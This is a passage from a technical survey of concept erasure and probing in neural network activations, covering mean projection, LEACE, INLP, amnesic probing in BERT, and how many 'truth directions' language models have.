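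These findings limit what we can conclude from a count of "truth-like" directions. Roger scored the twenty probes against the correct answers, so they track those answers on the datasets used. But a direction for another feature, such as what most people would say, also counts if that feature correlates with the correct answer in those datasets.

Accuracy may drop during recursive CCS because the activations have lost their information about truth or because CCS has switched to a feature with more variance. In the banana experiment, sentiment was still visible in a plot of the activations even though CCS's accuracy was at chance. A refitted logistic probe can distinguish these cases because it is trained on labels for the feature being measured.

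## When the information comes back after removal

After δ is projected out, no linear probe can lower its loss on the statements used to compute δ. Researchers usually want to know more, such as how accurate a probe is on new statements or within one topic, or whether a nonlinear classifier can still predict the label. Truth information can still be decodable in each of these cases.

### Separate data for each step

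If a researcher computes δ and refits the probe on the same sample, the algebra guarantees chance performance, so the result is not evidence about the model. He et al. compared this result with performance on new data. They erased attributes of faces, such as glasses or a smile, from the vectors that four image models compute for celebrity photographs. Linear probes trained and scored on the data used to fit the eraser always had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. On new people, the average AUROC for each image model was between 0.538 and 0.554 with linear probes and between 0.863 and 0.903 with small neural networks.

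Their design makes the test informative by using different people for each step:

1. Divide the people into five groups and set one aside for the final score.
2. Divide the rest into part A (80%) and part B (20%).
3. Compute the removal on part A and apply it to all the data.
4. Train the new probe on part B and score it on the group set aside.

Each of the five groups is set aside in turn. The split is by person because two photographs of the same face are too similar to count as independent. For truth datasets, the equivalent is to keep all statements about a city in the same group.

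A leak in this design can still come from sampling error. Let δ̂ = δ + ξ be the estimate of δ from n statements, a share p of them true, where ξ is the error. Projecting out δ̂ removes all of δ̂, so the part of δ = δ̂ − ξ that remains comes entirely from ξ. If we measure every direction in units of the standard deviation within a class, each coordinate of ξ has a variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)). In d dimensions, this gives

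squared remaining gap ≈ (d − 1)/(np(1 − p))

as long as δ is much longer than ξ. The length of δ itself drops out. With 1,116 statements, half of them true, and 4,096 activations, the remaining gap is about 3.8 standard deviations. A probe that knew its direction could be 97% accurate if the noise is Gaussian. He and colleagues use the formula only as a rough upper limit, since a real probe has to learn the direction from its own sample.

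The formula suggests a way to check whether a leak comes from sampling error. Doubling the number of statements used to compute δ halves a squared gap due to sampling error, but does not halve one that has another cause.

Computing δ on all the statements before splitting them causes the opposite problem. The class means are then equal over the whole dataset, so any gap between them in the training part has the reverse sign in the test part. If the parts are equal halves, each with the same number of true and false statements, then

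δ_test = −δ_train

A probe that beats the constant guess in training has w·δ_train > 0, so on the test half it gives true statements lower scores on average than false ones. Its accuracy there can fall below 50%, which may hide a leak that would appear on new statements.

### Outliers

Equal means limit what a linear probe can achieve in loss, but they do not limit its accuracy. Suppose each statement has two activations. Of the true statements, 90% are at (1, 1) and 10% at (−9, 1). The false statements are the mirror image, with 90% at (−1, −1) and 10% at (9, −1). For true statements, the first activation averages

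0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0

and for false ones it also averages 0. The difference between the means is therefore δ = (0, 2), and projecting it out leaves only the first activation. A threshold at 0 still classifies 90% of the statements correctly.

As in the example of eight statements, a refitted logistic probe would not find this threshold, because the outliers raise its loss too much. With a weight of 1, the loss averages 1.71 bits, compared with 1 bit for always answering 50%. Clipping the first activation to between −1 and 1 before refitting would expose the leak, because the class means would then be 0.8 and −0.8.

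The threshold's accuracy rises to 99% if only 1% of each class are outliers, at −99 for true statements and 99 for false ones. It can't reach 100%, because a threshold that separated the classes perfectly would also separate their means.

The Tukey median projection that Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed suits data like these. It replaces each class mean with the Tukey median, which is the point of greatest depth. A point's depth is the smallest number of data points in any half-space whose boundary passes through it, counting those on the boundary. In the example, 90% of the true statements are at (1, 1), so every such half-space for that point contains at least 90% of them. The medians are therefore (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the direction to project out is (1, 1)/√2.

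This moves the main cluster of each class to (0, 0), the true outliers to (−5, 5) and the false outliers to (5, −5). The best linear classifier can now get all of one class right but only the outliers of the other, for an accuracy of 55%.

In general, if a researcher projects out the direction between any point of depth t₁ among the true statements and any point of depth t₀ among the false ones, every linear classifier makes at least min(t₁, t₀) errors. This is because the two points coincide after the projection. If the boundary of any linear classifier is slid, without turning, until it passes through the shared point, at least t₁ true statements are on or beyond it on the "false" side, and at least t₀ false ones are on or beyond it on the "true" side. Sliding the boundary back can correct errors in only one of the classes. In the example, both depths are 90% of a class, or 45% of all statements,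 so accuracy is at most 55%.

However, the class means now differ, at (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), so a logistic probe can again achieve lower loss than the constant guess. On these data, no single projection prevents both an improvement in loss and high accuracy.

The general bound of n/(d + 1) errors is also weak for large models. For 558 true statements and 4,096 activations, it guarantees only one error. Efficient approximations may find a point with a depth of only about n/d². Results on real data can be better. On the gendered GloVe vectors, for example, mean projection brought accuracy close to chance, and outliers do not seem to have been a problem.

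### Removing a subspace from new data

Researchers sometimes compute directions on one dataset and remove them from another. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) did this with the language of a text instead of its truth. They computed a "language subspace" at each layer of four open models, using activations for 7,500 competition math problems from the MATH dataset in English and in machine translations into ten other languages. They then projected this subspace out of the activations for MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school problems in the same eleven languages, and tested whether linear probes could still identify the language.

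The table shows the accuracy after they removed ten directions at a middle layer. Guessing would give about 9%.

| Model | Frozen probe, language subspace removed | Frozen probe, high-variance directions removed | Refitted probe, language subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 36.4% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 18.6% | 100.0% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 29.1% | 100.0% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 99.2% | 100.0% |

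Refitted probes stayed above 99.7% at every layer and for every number of directions tested. In three of the four models, a researcher with only a frozen probe would have concluded that the removal had destroyed most of the language information. Removing the high-variance directions in the third column, which the researchers found without language labels, lowered the frozen scores by a similar amount, so those scores don't show that the removed directions are specific to language. Removing matched random directions left the frozen probes at 100%.

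The results don't contradict the theorem about equal means, because removing the subspace in the table guarantees equal means only on MATH. The subspace comes from the average activation of each of the eleven languages. The method subtracts a common reference point from each average, then finds the main directions in which the shifted averages vary. Eleven averages have at most ten independent differences, and the reference point is a weighted combination of the averages with weights that add up to one, so all ten directions together span every difference between the averages. Projecting them out makes the language means equal on MATH, and no linear probe can then beat the constant guess in loss on those activations. The means can still differ on MGSM, where the refitted probes were trained and tested.

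Punglia and colleagues conclude that the subspace does not capture all the language information. This is right for MGSM, but on the MATH activations used to compute the subspace, a refitted logistic probe would have found no language information after removal. They also tested a second subspace, made up of the main directions in which a problem's activations change between translations. This subspace may not contain the differences between the language means, so the theorem does not apply to it even on MATH.

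Sampling error alone probably can't explain the near-perfect scores. With 15,000 MATH activations per language pair and 3,584 dimensions per Qwen2.5-7B vector, the formula gives a remaining gap of about one standard deviation, far too little for 99.7% accuracy. More likely, the language means differ along other directions on MGSM, which has easier problems than MATH and professional translations.

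Another of their measurements supports this. At the layers where the ten directions captured least, they accounted for 41.5% to 59.2% of the squared distance between two translations of the same problem on held-out MATH problems, but only 24.0% to 44.8% on MGSM. The researchers computed the MGSM subspace from twice as many problems, which should, if anything, have raised its share. Refitting a probe on the held-out half of MATH would test this more directly.

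Some of their tests subtracted only a fraction of each vector's component in the subspace. A refitted probe can undo this by increasing its weights, so its success in those tests was expected.

In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues listed as a limitation of iterative nullspace projection that it assumes the training data is a large enough sample from the same distribution as the test data. A truth direction computed from one kind of statement may likewise fail on another kind because their distributions differ.

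### Groups within the data

A removal computed on a whole dataset can also leave the label readable within parts of it. Let δ_g be the average activation of the true statements in group g minus that of the false ones in the same group. An edit of the form x′ = Px + b changes this difference to Pδ_g. Applying the theorem about equal means to each group separately, we find that linear probes gain nothing within any group if and only if

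Pδ₁ = Pδ₂ = … = Pδ_G = 0

The edit must therefore remove the whole span of the group differences, which takes up to G directions for G groups.

For example, take two groups of equal size, each half true, with δ₁ = (2, 0) and δ₂ = (0, 2). The difference over the pooled data is δ = (1, 1). Projecting it out leaves a difference of (1, −1) in the first group and (−1, 1) in the second. These differences cancel in the pooled data, so a linear probe trained on both groups gains nothing from them, but a probe trained on one group can still use 71% of that group's original difference.

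If the groups contain different shares of true statements, the pooled difference also reflects the difference between the groups. For two groups, He and colleagues give the decomposition

Cov(x, y) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(m₁ − m₀)

Here q is the share of the data in group 1, ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the shares of true statements in the two groups, and m₀ and m₁ are the groups' average activations. The terms c₀ and c₁ are the covariances between the activations and the label within each group. Each is a multiple of the difference between that group's average activations on true and false statements.

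If both the shares and the averages differ, the last term is not zero. Then Cov(x, y), c₀ and c₁ can't all be zero, so an edit can hide the label both overall and within each group only if it also makes the two groups' averages equal. Including equal numbers of true and false statements in every topic avoids this conflict, so removing the span of the group differences also removes the pooled difference.

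The main example in He and colleagues' paper uses 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. They wanted to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment, while allowing others to diagnose a collapsed lung. A tube appears in 39% of the images with a collapsed lung and 1% of the others.

The researchers applied LEACE to vectors from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays. New classifiers then detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.804 on new patients. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the AUROC was 0.771, down from 0.870 before the removal, so the vectors still contained information about the tube beyond the diagnosis. An auditor who looked only at the overall AUROC might have missed this, because the diagnosis alone gives 0.886.

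Most of this leak is nonlinear. A logistic probe reached only 0.606 within the diagnosis groups. On the celebrity photographs, the AUROC within groups was 0.860 to 0.900. But logistic probes averaged only 0.579 on vectors from CLIP, one of the image models, and scored similarly on vectors from the others.

To remove the linear part, He and colleagues modified LEACE to remove the differences within both groups. In a follow-up analysis, they fitted each eraser on data that included the test images but not the images used to train the new probe. After ordinary LEACE, the logistic probe's AUROC was 0.564 for images without a collapsed lung and 0.530 for images with one. After the modified version, these values were 0.502 and 0.483, which fits the derivation.

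The modified version was no better in the main experiment, which tested the erasers on new patients. Among patients without a collapsed lung, the logistic AUROC was 0.651, compared with 0.608 after ordinary LEACE. Sampling error is the likely cause, because only about 100 images in this group showed a tube and the vectors have 768 dimensions. By the formula above, the remaining gap could be up to about 2.8 standard deviations. Removing more group differences therefore makes the estimate of each one less accurate, because it is based on fewer examples.

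Some edits make the label easier to decode within groups. A method proposed for medical images subtracts the pooled mean difference, δ, from the vectors of patients with the attribute. This changes the mean difference within a group from δ_g to δ_g − δ, which can be longer than δ_g. The edit raised the AUROC of a small neural network within the diagnosis groups from 0.877 to 0.944 on RAD-DINO vectors.

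*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) fitted separate linear probes within each class of the main task and found that a small overall leak does not generally mean a small leak within each class.

### Nonlinear probes

Group differences can let a nonlinear probe succeed where every linear probe fails. In the example with remaining differences (1, −1) and (−1, 1), reading the label requires knowing the group. If the activations also encode the group, a small neural network can use it to read the label. A nonlinear probe can also succeed when the classes have equal means but different spreads. For example, if true statements are at −2 and 2 and false ones at −1 and 1, squaring the activation separates them perfectly.

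On the GloVe vectors, a small neural network recovered gender slightly more accurately after iterative nullspace projection (85.0%) than after mean projection (81.6%). The iterative method removed many more dimensions, but this evidently did not make gender harder for the network to detect.

The result also depends on the choice of nonlinear probe. Ravfogel and colleagues mention that a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which compares words by their distance, predicted gender no better than chance from the same vectors the network had recovered it from. A single nonlinear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that no nonlinear information remains.

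*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could contain the label in encrypted form, and the paper conjectures that erasing a label is at least as hard as extracting it. Similarly, earlier erasers fitted with one kernel did not work well against other kernels.

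*MANCE* (2026) describes two later methods that come closer to removing the information completely. IGBP resembles iterative nullspace projection, but in each round it trains a nonlinear probe and moves the vectors towards the probe's decision boundary. Obliviator computes many random nonlinear features of each vector and repeatedly projects out the directions among them that best predict the label. Its output may have a different number of dimensions from the input, so a researcher can't always put it back into the original model.

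According to *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), training Obliviator too little can lose useful information. Training it too much before the erasure starts can produce representations so irregular that it has trouble removing the label.

LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), uses a projection that keeps a chosen number of dimensions and tries to match the whole distributions of the classes, not only their means. Nonlinear probes performed near chance in some settings, but the label became harder to recover only as the projection kept fewer dimensions, which also leaves less room for other information. The standard version worked poorly when the linear signal was strong, and applying the method in stages erased more.

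Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train two networks together in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. The first turns an activation vector x into a code z, and the second reconstructs x from z and the label. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on any statistical dependence between z and the label. Since the second network receives the label separately, z does not need to contain it.

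If z is fully independent of the label, no probe of any kind can predict the label from it. Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is also perfect, z keeps as much information about x as any code independent of the label can. The proof assumes that everything else in the data is independent of the label, which is false for the chest X-rays, where the diagnosis predicts the tube. Training also may not achieve full independence and perfect reconstruction. In their experiments on biographies, the method hid gender while preserving more information about professions than earlier methods, including versions of Obliviator trained with the profession labels.

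Even after perfect nonlinear erasure, the label can still be recovered if the group is known. He et al. give an example in which the label and the group are independent coin flips and the edited representation encodes only whether the two match. No classifier can predict the label better than chance from this representation alone, but the representation and the group together determine it exactly.

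## Removing the directions inside a running model

A probe can decode information that the model never uses. The remove-and-refit test can't detect this because it involves only saved activations and probes. To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers remove it while the model is running and measure how well the model then does its own task.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in activations, and stress the need for care in interpreting these findings. Suppose an activation vector has two coordinates and only the second depends on the label. If the next layer uses only the first, a probe will predict the label perfectly from the vector, but the model won't use that information.

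### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested which grammatical information BERT uses to predict words:

1. Run a text through the model up to a chosen layer.
2. Multiply each activation vector there by P, the projection that iterative nullspace projection (INLP) found for the property.
3. Let the rest of the model run on the edited vectors.
4. Compare the accuracy of the predicted words with the accuracy before the edit.

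Deleting hundreds of dimensions harms a model whatever they contain, so a drop in accuracy does not by itself show that BERT uses the property. The first control therefore deletes the same number of randomly chosen directions. In the second control, the researchers attach a 32-number code for the property's correct label to each edited vector and retrain the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage.

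The table shows the results for BERT's last layer. BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any edit was about 94%. A dependency label gives a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object.

| Property | Probe accuracy (majority guess) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after INLP | After random removal | After INLP, labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
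| Dependency label | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

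A probe can easily find phrase boundaries, but removing this information did not harm the model. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six is a small sample.

A null result applies only to the layer tested. When the researchers hid the word and removed phrase boundaries from the middle layers instead, BERT's predictions got worse. The researchers suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries early and no longer use them at the end.

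BERT's mistakes are also easier to explain by the loss of part-of-speech information than by general damage. When the researchers hid the target word and removed coarse part of speech, BERT's predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final" in the sentences they inspected. Of 12,700 positions that should hold a determiner, conjunction or punctuation mark, BERT put a noun or verb in 200 before the edit and 3,982 after it.

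### The same test with fewer directions

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test for three of the properties with three removal methods. INLP used 779 projections for dependency labels, 765 for fine part of speech and 240 for coarse. Mean projection and LEACE each used one projection per class, or 41, 45 and 12 respectively.

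For mean projection, they computed one direction per class by subtracting the average vector of all other words from the average vector of that class. This gives K directions for K classes, one more than the K − 1 needed to make the class means equal.

All three methods brought a new probe close to the majority guess:

| Probe accuracy | Dependency label | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
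|---|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | 11.4% | 13.2% | 31.8% |
| Before removal | 76.8% | 90.0% | 92.4% |
| After INLP | 9.7% | 10.8% | 33.9% |
| After mean projection | 14.3% | 16.7% | 24.1% |
| After LEACE | 14.3% | 16.3% | 25.9% |

The effects on word prediction were very different:

| Word accuracy | Dependency label | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
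| After INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Matched random removal for INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| After mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Matched random removal for mean projection | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| After LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Matched random removal for LEACE | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

For dependency labels and fine part of speech, INLP did less damage than random removal, so its results on this test are no evidence that BERT uses either property. Mean projection and LEACE did more damage than their random controls in all three cases, and those controls barely affected BERT. These figures come from a single run, but the gaps are large, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report similar results from other runs.

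For fine part of speech, the INLP result contradicts the original study, where random removal did much less damage than INLP. In the rerun, INLP ran for more rounds and removed 765 directions instead of 585, so the random control also removed more.

### More projections than dimensions

BERT's activation vectors have 768 numbers each, fewer than the 779 projections INLP used for dependency labels. Removing 779 random directions as a control therefore almost certainly deletes the whole space, so every vector becomes zero and BERT predicts the same word everywhere. For fine-grained part-of-speech labels, removing 765 random directions leaves three dimensions.

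The accuracy figures fit this explanation. Removing random directions for dependency labels left an accuracy of 4.67%, probably the share of one very common word. With the target word hidden, accuracy was also 4.67% in the rerun after removing 900 random directions and in Elazar and colleagues' study after removing 820.

The directions that INLP found overlapped, so removing them deleted fewer dimensions than there were directions. Of the 739 dimensions that the data originally filled, INLP left about 110 for dependency labels and 122 for fine part of speech, while random removal left none and three. The random control therefore removed more dimensions than the method it was supposed to match, which may be why it did more damage. A better control for dependency labels would delete 629 random dimensions, as many as INLP removed.

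(The dimension counts are approximate. One of them goes up by 17 after mean projection, which is impossible for an exact projection and probably reflects rounding.)

Even with a better control, INLP would delete most of BERT's representation, so it would be hard to tell which part of the deletion hurt the predictions. For coarse part of speech, where INLP did beat the random control, it lowered word accuracy by 21 points. Mean projection lowered it by 7 and LEACE by 4, although a new linear probe could barely detect the label after any of the three.

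Restoring the labels after mean projection or LEACE raised word accuracy to between 96.6% and 96.8%. After INLP, restoring them raised accuracy to 87.1%, 92.2% and 96.6% for the three properties. Elazar and colleagues found that attaching the labels to unedited vectors adds three to four points, so full recovery would be about 97% or 98%, not 94%.

This control, which restores the labels and retrains the output layer, is easy to pass because retraining can also repair damage other than the loss of the label. For fine part of speech, a retrained output layer was 92.2% accurate using the label and roughly 122 remaining dimensions. Restoring the labels after removing the same number of random directions would show how much of the recovery comes from retraining.

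### Erasing at every layer

When researchers edit only one layer, later layers may recover the information. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers and trained new probes on the layers after it. When the input words were not masked, these probes lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The method they used, INLP, removes only linearly decodable information, so later layers could make the remaining information linearly decodable again.

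*LEACE* introduces concept scrubbing, which erases a concept at every layer. The procedure fits an eraser at the first layer, edits the activations, runs the next layer on the edited activations, and fits the next eraser to that layer's output. Fitting all the erasers to the original model's activations could fail because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive.

The test again used part of speech, but in language models that predict the next token. Removing the part-of-speech directions from LLaMA 7B raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it unchanged. An older method called SAL, which uses an orthogonal projection and can also make the class means equal, raised the loss to 3.24. If the researchers had used only SAL, they would have concluded that LLaMA relies much more heavily on part of speech.

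LEACE may also overstate how much a model relies on the removed information. In Pythia 12B, concept scrubbing raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 from guessing by token frequency alone. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information could still use token frequencies. Some of the damage probably comes from giving later layers vectors unlike any they received in training.

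The method also affects which layer seems to matter. *LEACE* edited one layer of BERT at a time and found that INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11.

### Vectors that match no sentence

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, argue that this problem comes from the idea of removal itself. They had BERT choose between "locks" and "lock" in sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", after editing its representation of whether the subject was singular or plural. Removing that information would leave a vector in which the subject is neither, and no English sentence corresponds to such a vector.

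They scored each edit with separate probes. For a property with two values, the completeness of a removal is

1 − 2|p − ½|

where p is the probability that the probe gives to one of the values. INLP scored 0.33, which means that on average the probe still gave one value a probability of about 83%. A related method, AlterRep, uses the same classifiers to move each vector to the opposite side of their boundaries. It had a completeness of 1.00 for swapping singular and plural, and BERT then chose the wrong verb form almost every time.

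INLP could have scored low even if it removed the information, because the scoring probes were frozen, and a frozen probe can make confident but wrong predictions on vectors unlike its training data. Canby and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Their results favor swapping a property over removing it to test what a model uses, but they can't replace a refitted probe for testing what a removal left behind.

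### Small models that track a running state

In the BERT experiments, the removed property was at most one of many clues to the next word. Jiang instead trained models to output the same quantity that the probe decodes. The first task is the bracket task, with depths from 0 to 10. The second, Parity, is the task of telling whether the number of ones is odd or even. In the third, S₃, the model tracks which of six possible orders three objects are in as they are rearranged.

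The models had four layers and 128 numbers per vector. Each task was run with five architectures and four random seeds, and refitted probes recovered almost fully after one removal in all but two of the 60 runs. The model's accuracy after such a removal is therefore weak evidence about whether it needs the information.

Jiang measures the damage as a share of the accuracy above chance:

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after)/(accuracy before − chance)

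On Parity and S₃, removing the probe's direction caused a relative drop of at most 4.9%. On the bracket task, it cost the Transformer close to a third of its accuracy. Without the refitted probes, one might have concluded that the models don't use the state on the first two tasks and do on the third. (An appendix gives single-direction drops of about 19% and 32% on Parity, which conflict with the 4.9% limit, so it is not certain that one removal is harmless there.)

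The next experiment removed up to 100 directions found by INLP. The table gives averages over four seeds, with standard deviations for the relative drop. Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer alternatives to the Transformer, and LSTM and GRU are older recurrent networks. Chance accuracy is 50% on Parity and 16.7% on S₃.

| Task | Model | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy | Relative drop, INLP | Relative drop, random |
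|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 96 | 65.6% | 94.5 ± 5.3% | 0.1% |
| Parity | Mamba | 72 | 51.2% | 46.4 ± 39.6% | 0.0% |
| Parity | Mamba-2 | 66 | 51.7% | 97.2 ± 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Parity | LSTM | 100 | 85.9% | 96.5 ± 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Parity | GRU | 100 | 64.6% | 77.9 ± 40.4% | 2.4% |
| S₃ | Transformer | 96 | 19.4% | 96.8 ± 1.0% | 3.9% |
| S₃ | Mamba | 97 | 22.2% | 97.4 ± 3.0% | 1.0% |
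| S₃ | Mamba-2 | 77 | 18.4% | 98.1 ± 1.1% | 2.1% |
| S₃ | LSTM | 100 | 56.1% | 92.5 ± 7.8% | 0.0% |
| S₃ | GRU | 100 | 34.9% | 85.3 ± 9.3% | 2.8% |

In nine of the ten rows, the models lost most of their accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions barely reduced it. Jiang concludes that the models depend on the directions that INLP finds.

On the bracket task, removing 100 random directions also did serious damage, so the fair comparison is at 32 directions. Removing 32 directions with INLP caused a relative drop of 83% in the Transformer, compared with 4% for random directions. In the LSTM, the drops were 57% and 28%, which is much weaker evidence.

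New probes fell to chance accuracy in every run for only three of the table's rows: Mamba on Parity and Mamba-2 on both tasks. In the LSTM on Parity, a new probe was still 85.9% accurate after 100 removals, although the model had lost nearly all its accuracy. The paper's objection to single-direction tests applies here too. The model clearly relied on the removed directions, but the experiment can't show what would happen if the information were gone.

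The results also vary widely between seeds. The GRU's result on Parity, 77.9 ± 40.4%, is roughly what you would get if three runs lost 98% and the fourth lost 17%.

One of the four Mamba runs on Parity is especially puzzling. After 23 removals, a new probe was at chance (51.4%), yet the model solved the task as well as before. The directions were removed at the last of the four layers, which is followed only by a normalization and the output layer. If, as is usual, the normalization mainly rescales each vector and the output layer is linear, the output layer is almost a linear probe. The model's success would then mean that a nearly linear rule could still decode the answer and that the logistic probe failed to find it.

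### Larger pretrained models

Jiang repeated the erasure on the Transformer Pythia-160M and on Mamba-130M, after training both further on the tasks. Jiang removed at most 256 directions from the models' 768-dimensional vectors, and only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance.

| Task | Model | Probe before | Probe after | Relative drop, INLP | Relative drop, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 98.1% | 53.8% | 71.3 ± 35.2% | 2.4% |
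| Parity | Mamba-130M | 98.0% | 63.5% | 88.6 ± 19.1% | 1.3% |
| Brackets | Pythia-160M | 98.5% | 42.0% | 91.8 ± 10.0% | 41.8% |
| Brackets | Mamba-130M | 98.7% | 49.2% | 71.3 ± 14.9% | 10.3% |

Because most of the erasures were incomplete, the paper calls these drops a lower bound on the drops that complete erasure would cause. That is reasonable if INLP is used to finish the erasure, but another method could remove the linear information with a much smaller edit and do less damage.

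Removing a probe's direction does not always do the most harm at the layers where the probe is most accurate. On the bracket task, the probe for Mamba-130M was most accurate at the last layer (99.0%), but removing its direction there caused a relative drop of 0.7%. The same kind of removal four layers earlier caused a drop of 46.3%.

A model may still use a layer even when removing a direction from it causes only a small drop. In a separate test on Parity, Jiang ran Mamba-130M on one input but replaced a single vector in the second-to-last layer with the vector from another input that had a different answer. This moved the output 97.5% of the way to the other input's answer, so the model evidently used that vector, even though removing any one direction from it had little effect.

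### Do wider vectors store the answer more redundantly?

Jiang explains the incomplete erasures by saying that 768 numbers hold the target "far more redundantly" than 128 do. The equal-means theorem shows that this can't be true in every sense. Parity has two classes, so after the single direction δ is removed, a linear probe gains nothing from the vectors on the data used to compute δ, whether they have 128 numbers or 768. S₃ requires removing at most five directions, and the eleven bracket depths require at most ten.

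The paper also removed all the directions used by one multi-class probe, again at most five for S₃ and ten for brackets. Refitted probes still recovered because the removed directions were the wrong ones, although there were enough of them.

The pretrained models seem redundant in Alex Mennen's sense, since many orthogonal directions each predict the label. But the results don't show that width is the cause. On Parity, erasure in Pythia-160M stopped after an average of 140 directions, or 18% of its width, while the small models took 52% to 78% of theirs. Some of the Pythia runs stopped only because they reached the limit, so 18% is an underestimate. The models also differ in their training and number of layers.

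The way Jiang fits the probes may also add rounds. Jiang divides each activation by its standard deviation σ before fitting, then divides the probe's weights by σ to convert them back to the original coordinates. A heavy penalty on large weights would normally make the probe's weights point along δ. With this rescaling, they point along δ with each component divided by the variance of its activation, σ². The penalty therefore no longer turns the probe towards δ, the one direction whose removal would finish removing the linearly decodable truth information.

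### What removing δ would show

The paper reports no run with mean projection or LEACE, though either would be easy to add. For Parity, a researcher would compute δ on one set of strings and project it out while the model runs on new ones. A probe refitted on further strings would show whether the removal carries over to new data. The control would be to remove a random direction with similar variance. Jiang already uses this control for single-direction tests, where it caused relative drops of at most 0.4%.

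If the refitted probe were at chance and the model failed, the later layers would depend on the linear information that δ removes, and deleting 100 directions would have been unnecessary. If the probe were at chance but the model still succeeded, the later layers would have to be using something else. This could be nonlinear information, or differences between the classes that vary with position in the string and cancel out in the overall average. Much of the damage from INLP would then come from other things it deleted. If the refitted probe recovered on new strings, the experiment would again provide little evidence about what the model needs.

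On Parity and S₃, nearly all the erasures in the small models were at the last layer, where the output layer is almost a linear probe. The equal-means theorem then implies that the output layer can hardly have a lower loss than a constant guess on the strings used to compute the class means. Failure there would be close to a mathematical certainty, so we would learn little about the model from it. Erasing at an earlier layer would be a better test because the layers after it could still use nonlinear information.

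## What the tests show about the number of truth directions

Researchers have counted truth directions in three ways. Some count the orthogonal probes that classify statements well. Others count the directions they must remove before linear probes can no longer detect truth in any kind of statement. Still others count the directions along which editing a model's activations changes its answers. These counts can differ widely for the same activations. For example, one direction can be enough to classify both affirmative and negated statements, even though researchers must remove two to stop linear probes from classifying either kind.

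### Three different counts

The readout count is the number of mutually orthogonal probes that each classify statements well. Roger's count of twenty recursive CCS directions is an example. The readout count depends on the accuracy the researcher requires, and it can be large even when every probe reads a copy of the same signal.

The removal count is the number of directions a researcher must project out so that no linear probe gains anything within any kind of statement. By the argument about groups within the data, it equals the number of linearly independent mean differences δ_g, where each kind of statement g has its own δ_g, so it is one when there is a single kind. The count depends on how finely the researcher divides the statements, but not on how anyone trains a probe.

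The editing count is the number of mutually orthogonal directions that change the model's answers when a researcher adds them to the activations or projects them out. This count can exceed the number of directions the model uses. Suppose the later layers compute a linear score β·x and answer "true" when it is positive. Adding a direction u changes the score in proportion to β·u. Five orthogonal directions can each have a cosine of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 with β, so a large enough step along any of them switches the answer, although the model uses only β.

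### Affirmative and negated statements

Probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, traced this failure to a two-dimensional subspace spanned by a general direction and a polarity direction. The general direction separates true from false statements with or without "not". The polarity direction also separates them, but true and false statements swap sides when the sentence contains "not". *Truth is Universal* reports such a subspace in several models, including Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. A classifier built on this subspace distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

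In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) measured the effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, by writing each fact in four forms: affirmative or negated, true or false. The results are AUC (or AUROC) values, which give the chance that a true statement outscores a false one. A value of 0 means that every false statement outscores every true one.

An axis fitted on affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. In about 92% of pairs of one true and one false negated statement, the false one therefore scored higher. The general direction, which combines the affirmative and negated mean differences, had an AUC of 0.954 on negated statements.

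A small example shows what this means for removal. Let every statement of a given kind have the same two activations:

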